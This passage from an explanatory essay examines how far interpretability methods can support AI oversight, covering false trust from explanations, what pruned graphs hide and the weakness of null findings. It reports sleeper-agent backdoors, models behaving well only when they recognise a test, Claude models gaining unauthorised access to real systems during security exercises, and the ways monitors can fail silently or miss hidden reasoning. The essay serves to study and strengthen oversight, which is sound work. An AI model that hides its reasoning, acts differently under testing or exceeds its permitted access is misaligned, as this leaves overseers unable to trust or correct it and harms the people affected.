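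Without evidence of this kind, researchers can dismiss any mismatch as "error". Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss a similar problem in linguistics, where theorists separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what a speaker actually does. They accept that a language model's mistakes don't necessarily show that it lacks an ability. But they warn that claims about performance limits need independent support, because otherwise theorists can use them to explain away any result that contradicts a favourite theory.

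Researchers can avoid part of the dilemma by publishing the simple graph and listing the exception beside it. Readers then learn the general method and the known failures without treating the failures as part of the method.

### Scoring explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to make such choices more systematic. They first ask whether an explanation is valid, which means it must concern the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain step by step and make testable predictions. The straightforward explanation meets all four conditions, so they need further criteria to show what is wrong with it.

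They collect these criteria, which they call explanatory virtues, from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They consider three the most important. One is simplicity. Another is fruitfulness, which means success on data that were not available when someone devised the explanation. The last comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, so that nobody can easily patch it to fit awkward results. In their definition, an explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit increases

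hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) measures the complexity of E.

We can apply this formula to the two graphs of the shape network. Suppose we state the simple graph's true error rate, 10.5 percent, along with the graph. Each yes-or-no test then lowers its score by 0.48 bits on average, while the exact graph loses nothing. If describing the exception takes 20 extra bits, the exact graph scores higher than the simple one after about 42 tests. With enough data, then, adding any exception that has a short description raises the score. If the mismatches are noise, we would have to list them one by one, and on average the list would take at least as many bits as it saved.

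So we can use the formula to separate noise from pattern, but not to tell whether a pattern is an error or another mechanism. The result also depends on how we measure complexity. The two graphs have the same variables and arrows, so they are equally simple if we count entities, but not if we count the bits needed to write them down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question for interpretability.

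They also compare existing methods. Circuits do well on accuracy and testability, but researchers usually explain one task at a time and have few general principles about which circuits to expect or how they combine. Compact proofs do better because they measure both how well an explanation fits and how simple it is.

### A limit on short explanations

In May 2026 Suzuki and Wang proved that four things can't all be true of an AI system. It works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is short enough for people to understand. For a prompt x, a reply y and an explanation e, they show that

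−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2·log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives the reply, |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits needed for one character. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the reply from the prompt, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the prompt or the reply.

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program. If an explanation is completely faithful, a fixed procedure can use it to calculate the probability Q(y|x) of every possible reply y. A standard code, which gives likelier replies shorter codewords, can then specify y with about −log Q(y|x) more bits. The explanation and those bits are enough to produce y from x, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that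 mark where the explanation ends.

This limit is mild for one prompt. The shortest program for a reply is never much longer than the reply, so the inequality doesn't rule out a faithful explanation of about the same length. But an explanation of the whole system has to work for every prompt, and we can apply the inequality to a long list of prompts treated as one input. Suppose a model answers a million factual questions correctly and with near certainty, and each answer contains 20 bits that nobody could work out from the questions or the other answers. A completely faithful explanation has to contain those facts, so it needs about 20 million bits, which would take 43 hours to read non-stop.

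The theorem counts an explanation as faithful only if someone can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. This definition can also cover internal activations, if we count them as part of the output. But the theorem doesn't directly limit explanations that are, say, 99 percent accurate, and Suzuki and Wang leave degrees of faithfulness to later work.

The theorem also assumes that the right outputs are complex, but nobody can measure this complexity in practice. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that language is complex in this sense, and point out that text generation did not work well until large language models arrived.

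The theorem still allows two kinds of explanation. One is a simpler stand-in that performs worse than the original. The inequality also applies to the stand-in, so a stand-in described in 1 million bits would leave about 19 of the 20 bits in each factual answer undetermined. The other kind covers only the part of the system's behavior that matters for some purpose, which is what Suzuki and Wang recommend. A short rule is enough to judge whether two pairs are both the same or both different, so the theorem doesn't prevent a short graph from being completely faithful on that task. A short graph can also describe how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", but it can't include every capital the model knows.

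## Do readable graphs give overseers false confidence?

A readable graph can give overseers false confidence if they treat it as evidence about the parts of a network it leaves out. Overseers, such as a developer's safety team or a government tester, usually have to decide whether a whole system is safe to use, but most graphs describe only one behavior or prompt. Experiments on other kinds of explanation also suggest that persuasive explanations make people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it is right.

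### Persuasive explanations and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how explanations affect people who cannot check an answer for themselves. High-school graduates each saw eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants received a fixed payment plus 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

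The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the text the model wrote while working on the problem, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A second model wrote the arguments after the first had answered.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
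|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| The model's working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Participants found the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it. They also accepted the most wrong answers with that argument, and the fewest when they saw arguments on both sides.

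These differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about seven percentage points, even if every judgment was independent. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four points compared with no explanation, which could easily be chance. The 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could also be chance, though that is less likely. The strongest result is that people accepted right answers about 14 points more often when they saw the one-sided argument or the model's working, but even that difference is only about two standard errors.

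The one-sided argument raised the share of correct judgments from 53.8 to 58.3 percent, because it increased acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. False trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 43.9 percent with the one-sided argument and 47.3 percent with no explanation, the worst result of the five. Their conclusion that such explanations persuade without informing is therefore too strong.

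People judged the model's answers less accurately when they found its working helpful. They accepted 86.7 percent of those answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they did not find the working helpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. This is partly because most of the answers with unhelpful working were wrong, so rejecting them was usually right.

Two-sided arguments did not help everyone. People who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged correctly 64.0 percent of the time with two-sided arguments and 47.4 percent with no explanation. But people who said they immediately knew the answer judged correctly 61.5 percent of the time with two-sided arguments and 80.0 percent with no explanation. These subgroups are small, but an expert who can already check a claim may gain little from reading a case against it.

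### From text to graphs

This experiment is only indirect evidence about causal graphs. The participants read text and judged single answers, while an overseer looks at a diagram, judges a system, and can often run experiments on it. A diagram might be less persuasive than fluent prose, or it might be more persuasive because it looks like the result of a measurement.

Some of the earlier experiments that Palod and colleagues review come closer to testing faithfulness. Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful and genuine explanations equally trustworthy. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not these were right. Kim and colleagues, studying language models, found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied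 less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed inconsistencies.

Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they try to explain it in detail. Readers of a causal graph could make the same mistake, because it is easy to follow the arrows from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and feel they understand the model. They can check their understanding by predicting the result of an intervention before seeing it.

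How convincing an explanation seems also depends on the reader's expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson, though a doctor would notice the faulty reasoning. Few people have the expertise to examine a causal graph, so many overseers will instead read a plain-language summary, perhaps written by a language model. Such a summary can distort even a faithful explanation by overinterpreting it, leaving parts out or inventing causal claims. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore want these summaries verified and suggest restricting their format.

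In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) would rather not use explanations to win people's trust at all. They distinguish trust, which is a psychological state, from reliance, which depends on consistent performance that people can verify. They think experts should certify AI systems by testing their outputs, and that studying a model's internals should remain a technical tool. They also cite Hoffman's review of 34 systems that generate explanations, which found that interactive explanations helped users most but were the least common.

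For a causal graph, the closest equivalent to a two-sided argument would be a list of the evidence against it, published alongside the graph. The list could include the interventions whose results the graph predicted wrongly, how much influence pruning removed, and any rival graph that fits equally well. Ameisen and colleagues' scores for the influence of error nodes already provide some of this information. A new experiment would be needed to find out whether overseers judge systems better with the whole list.

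### What the pruned part can hide

Overseers often want to know that a model does not use some piece of information, or has no dangerous mechanism. A graph is much better evidence that a mechanism contributes to a result than that no other mechanism does.

Suppose a bank's model adds up contributions from its features and approves a loan if the total is positive. For one applicant, income contributes 5.5 and debts contribute −2.5. Twenty other features respond to details of the applicant's neighbourhood and contribute −0.1 each.

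The absolute values of the contributions sum to 10. Income and debts together account for 80 percent of this total, and each of the twenty neighbourhood features accounts for 1 percent. Pruning the graph to keep 80 percent of the total removes all the neighbourhood features.

| Applicant | Income | Debts | Neighbourhood features | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 5.5 | −2.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 | approve |
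| Second applicant, same neighbourhood | 4.5 | −3.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | refuse |
| Second applicant's finances, another neighbourhood | 4.5 | −3.5 | 0 | 1.0 | approve |

We can easily confirm that income contributes to the first decision. Without it, the total falls from 1.0 to −4.5 and the model refuses the loan, as the pruned graph predicts. But an overseer would be wrong to conclude from the same graph that the neighbourhood plays no part. The neighbourhood causes the second applicant's refusal, since the model approves applicants with the same finances elsewhere.

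Testing the omitted features one at a time would not reveal the problem, because removing any one of them changes the total by only 0.1. Removing all twenty together would reverse the second decision but not the first. In a real network, the effects of removing many components together can also cancel out.

An overseer who already suspects that an applicant's neighbourhood affects the decision can test this without a graph, by changing the address on the application and seeing whether the decision changes. Excluding influences that nobody has thought of is harder, because there is no obvious input to change.

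The graph can support a limited claim that something is absent if the researchers who built it report how much they pruned. For the first applicant, income and debts give a total of 3.0. The absolute values of the omitted contributions add up to 2.0, so those contributions could not have reversed the decision. For the second applicant, income and debts give 1.0, so the omitted contributions could reverse the decision, and they do. This reasoning covers one applicant at a time and assumes that contributions are additive. Any error nodes would also count as omitted, because nobody knows what they represent.

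### Finding nothing

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, calls false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of such research. It gives the hypothetical example of a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computations and announces that it found no deception circuit, even though one could exist in the other 70 percent.

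We can estimate how much such a search shows. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model contains the mechanism. The team examines a share c of the model and recognises the mechanism with probability d if it lies in that share. If the model does not contain the mechanism, the team reports one by mistake with probability f. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the mechanism exists is

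p·c·d / [p·c·d + (1 − p)·f]

after the team reports it, and

p·(1 − c·d) / [p·(1 − c·d) + (1 − p)·(1 − f)]

after the team finds nothing. The next table assumes that p is 10 percent and that the team never overlooks the mechanism in the part it examines.

| Share examined | False alarm rate | Probability after a report | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 77% | 7.3% |
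| 30% | 10% | 25% | 8.0% |
| 95% | 1% | 91% | 0.6% |

With 30 percent coverage and few false alarms, a positive finding raises the probability from 10 to 77 percent, but finding nothing lowers it only to 7.3 percent. Better coverage makes finding nothing much more informative. Positive findings can also be weak evidence, as the middle row shows. For example, the false carry in Llama could have led researchers to report a mechanism the model does not use.

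The calculation assumes that the mechanism lies in one place and is equally likely to be anywhere in the model. A team that chooses where to look may do better. But nobody has a good way to measure how much of a large model has been examined, which is also why Barez and colleagues' 30 percent is hypothetical. In their second example, a team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behavior. A feature with a harmless label could still contribute to deception, and the team would miss it.

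Researchers can more easily measure how often a search recognizes a mechanism, because they can plant one and look for it. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears, so ordinary behavioral tests can miss the bad behavior. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues detected it from the models' activations. This is evidence that internal methods can find what behavioral tests miss, although a planted mechanism may be easier to detect than one that arises in ordinary training.

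Attribution graphs describe a replacement model, and Barez and colleagues point out that a mechanism missing from the replacement may still exist in the original. In the graph of Haiku's refusal, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so finding no suspicious feature at those words would have been little evidence that the original model had none.

Removing a known mechanism does not prove that a network is safe either. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical report that a deception circuit has been completely removed, when a backup pathway has taken over its role. Backup heads in GPT-2 did something similar on a harmless task.

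Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report which part of a model they examined, which tools they used, and the limits of those tools, and that they word their claims narrowly. For example, researchers might say they found no deception circuit among the nodes and arrows with the top 10 percent of attribution scores. The equivalent statement for the loan model would be that no neighbourhood feature is among those that account for 80 percent of the influence. That is true, and it lets the reader see that a fifth of the influence is unexplained.

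### Internal evidence in safety assessments

*White-Box Interpretability* summarises the methods Anthropic used to assess one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview, with internal evidence. One was a sparse autoencoder for a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The labels of its features include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find out which features mattered, Anthropic used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly.

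Suppose an "avoiding suspicion" feature is active when a model deletes a log file. If suppressing the feature stops the deletion, we have evidence that the feature can influence this behavior. If the feature is inactive, we learn much less about whether the model is hiding something, because the relevant information may be in another layer or in a feature with a different label. Gradients can also miss influences, as they did in the search for circuits.

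Simpler internal methods sometimes work better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. This recognition makes test results hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently elsewhere. In a Claude Sonnet model, simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs, was more effective than more complex methods.

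Researchers can use steering to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, then repeat the test. If the model behaves worse, its earlier good behavior probably depended partly on that recognition. If its behavior stays the same, the recognition may not have mattered, or the steering may have failed to remove it. To distinguish these cases, researchers need separate evidence that the steering worked.

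Internal evidence can also help people investigate harm that has already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Investigators cannot tell from actions alone whether the models believed the instructions or noticed that the systems were real and carried on, but evidence from inside the models could help.

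The search for the incidents also shows how hard it is to be sure that no others exist. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

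Finding the four known cases again is a useful check, but four are too few to establish a high detection rate. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The wider scan is still much stronger evidence than the first, because Anthropic stated what it covered and tested it on known cases. Researchers who look for dangerous mechanisms inside a model could likewise state what their search covered and test it on mechanisms planted for that purpose.

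In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network and deliberately allowed it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A good explanation should identify what differed between those nine runs and the other 34. An attribution graph traces the influences on particular output tokens, but an agent may produce thousands of tokens in one run. A graph of one decisive step could show what contributed to that step without explaining why most runs went differently.

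### How much should oversight depend on interpretability?

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for more work on mechanistic interpretability. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reports that he was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" in the next five to ten years. Such a tool is appealing because a scan can show a problem before it affects behavior. Overseers might want one to detect sleeper agents, for example, since ordinary tests can fail to activate the trigger.

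Hendrycks and Hiscott think the comparison to an MRI scan supports a less detailed kind of research. An MRI scan detects blood flow and shows which brain areas are associated with an activity, but it cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. They argue that AI models, like brains and the weather, are complex systems whose behavior depends on huge numbers of weak interactions, and meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule.

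They also doubt that anyone can compress a model stored in terabytes into an explanation of less than a kilobyte, which would be over a billion times smaller. If that were possible, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. Like Suzuki and Wang's theorem, this argument is much stronger against a short explanation of a whole model than against a graph of one behavior.

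Their argument about exceptions is more important for oversight. A compressed explanation tends to keep the general pattern and lose the unusual cases, where many of the risks lie. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that "explanation may be detrimental in domains where exceptions are common", because people who look for an explanation may overlook the exceptions. An overseer of the loan model could make this mistake by studying a typical approval.

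Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most, barely changed when researchers randomised some of a network's layers. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to other kinds in a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding components for one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

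These four failures justify testing every explanation, but most don't concern causal graphs. Only the Chinchilla study resembles a circuit analysis, and its result suggests that the explanation holds only within a limited range. Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" also predates the investigations of 2026.

They would prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behavior. It can be useful without a detailed account of the mechanism, but it raises some of the same problems. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions from one dataset often work less well on related tasks, and that users get no warning when they stop working. A direction can also change a behavior without being one the model ordinarily uses, so successful steering doesn't establish why the model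 acted as it did.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, says it has also moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on concrete safety problems where it can measure progress. The team considers interpretability good for producing unexpected insights but poor at giving complete or precise explanations, and treats it as a way to strengthen other safety methods.

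One problem it has chosen is to find out why a model took a particular harmful action. If a model adds a security flaw to important code, it may have done so deliberately or because it was confused, and developers should respond differently in each case. Investigators can look for evidence for and against each explanation of that one action. They do not have to prove that the model is safe in general, which would require a claim about everything they have not examined.

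By December 2026 Anthropic's team had made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts about full reverse-engineering, but they wanted to reduce the resources for mechanistic interpretability, while Lindsey argues that safety work increasingly needs evidence from inside models.

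One reason is that overseers may learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's other main example is investigating incidents, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" or which features of the situation influenced it.

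Investigation and monitoring require different kinds of evidence. An investigator starts with a known event and looks for its causes, so even an incomplete graph can help if it identifies one contributing mechanism. A monitor has to detect unnoticed events, and overseers may assume nothing is wrong when it raises no alert. Barez and colleagues warn that a monitor based on features can fail silently if those features stop tracking the intended concept on new inputs. They recommend checking how well the monitor performs in real use and combining it with safeguards based on behavior, so that one can catch what the other misses.

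They regard interpretability as one part of such a combination and would not require complete understanding before every deployment, partly because of the cost. Training cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours, and the largest models have far more parameters. Spending money and time on this could delay safeguards that would reduce risk sooner.

The main practical disagreement is therefore about how much internal evidence adds to cheaper methods. The results so far are mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues' detection of sleeper agents suggests that internal evidence can help. But Barez and colleagues also cite experiments with AI agents that investigate other models, in which current internal tools did not clearly improve on tests of behavior alone. A direct comparison would give two teams the same set of models, some with planted problems, and let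 only one team look inside them. The overseers could then compare the problems each team found, the false alarms it raised, and the cost of each method.
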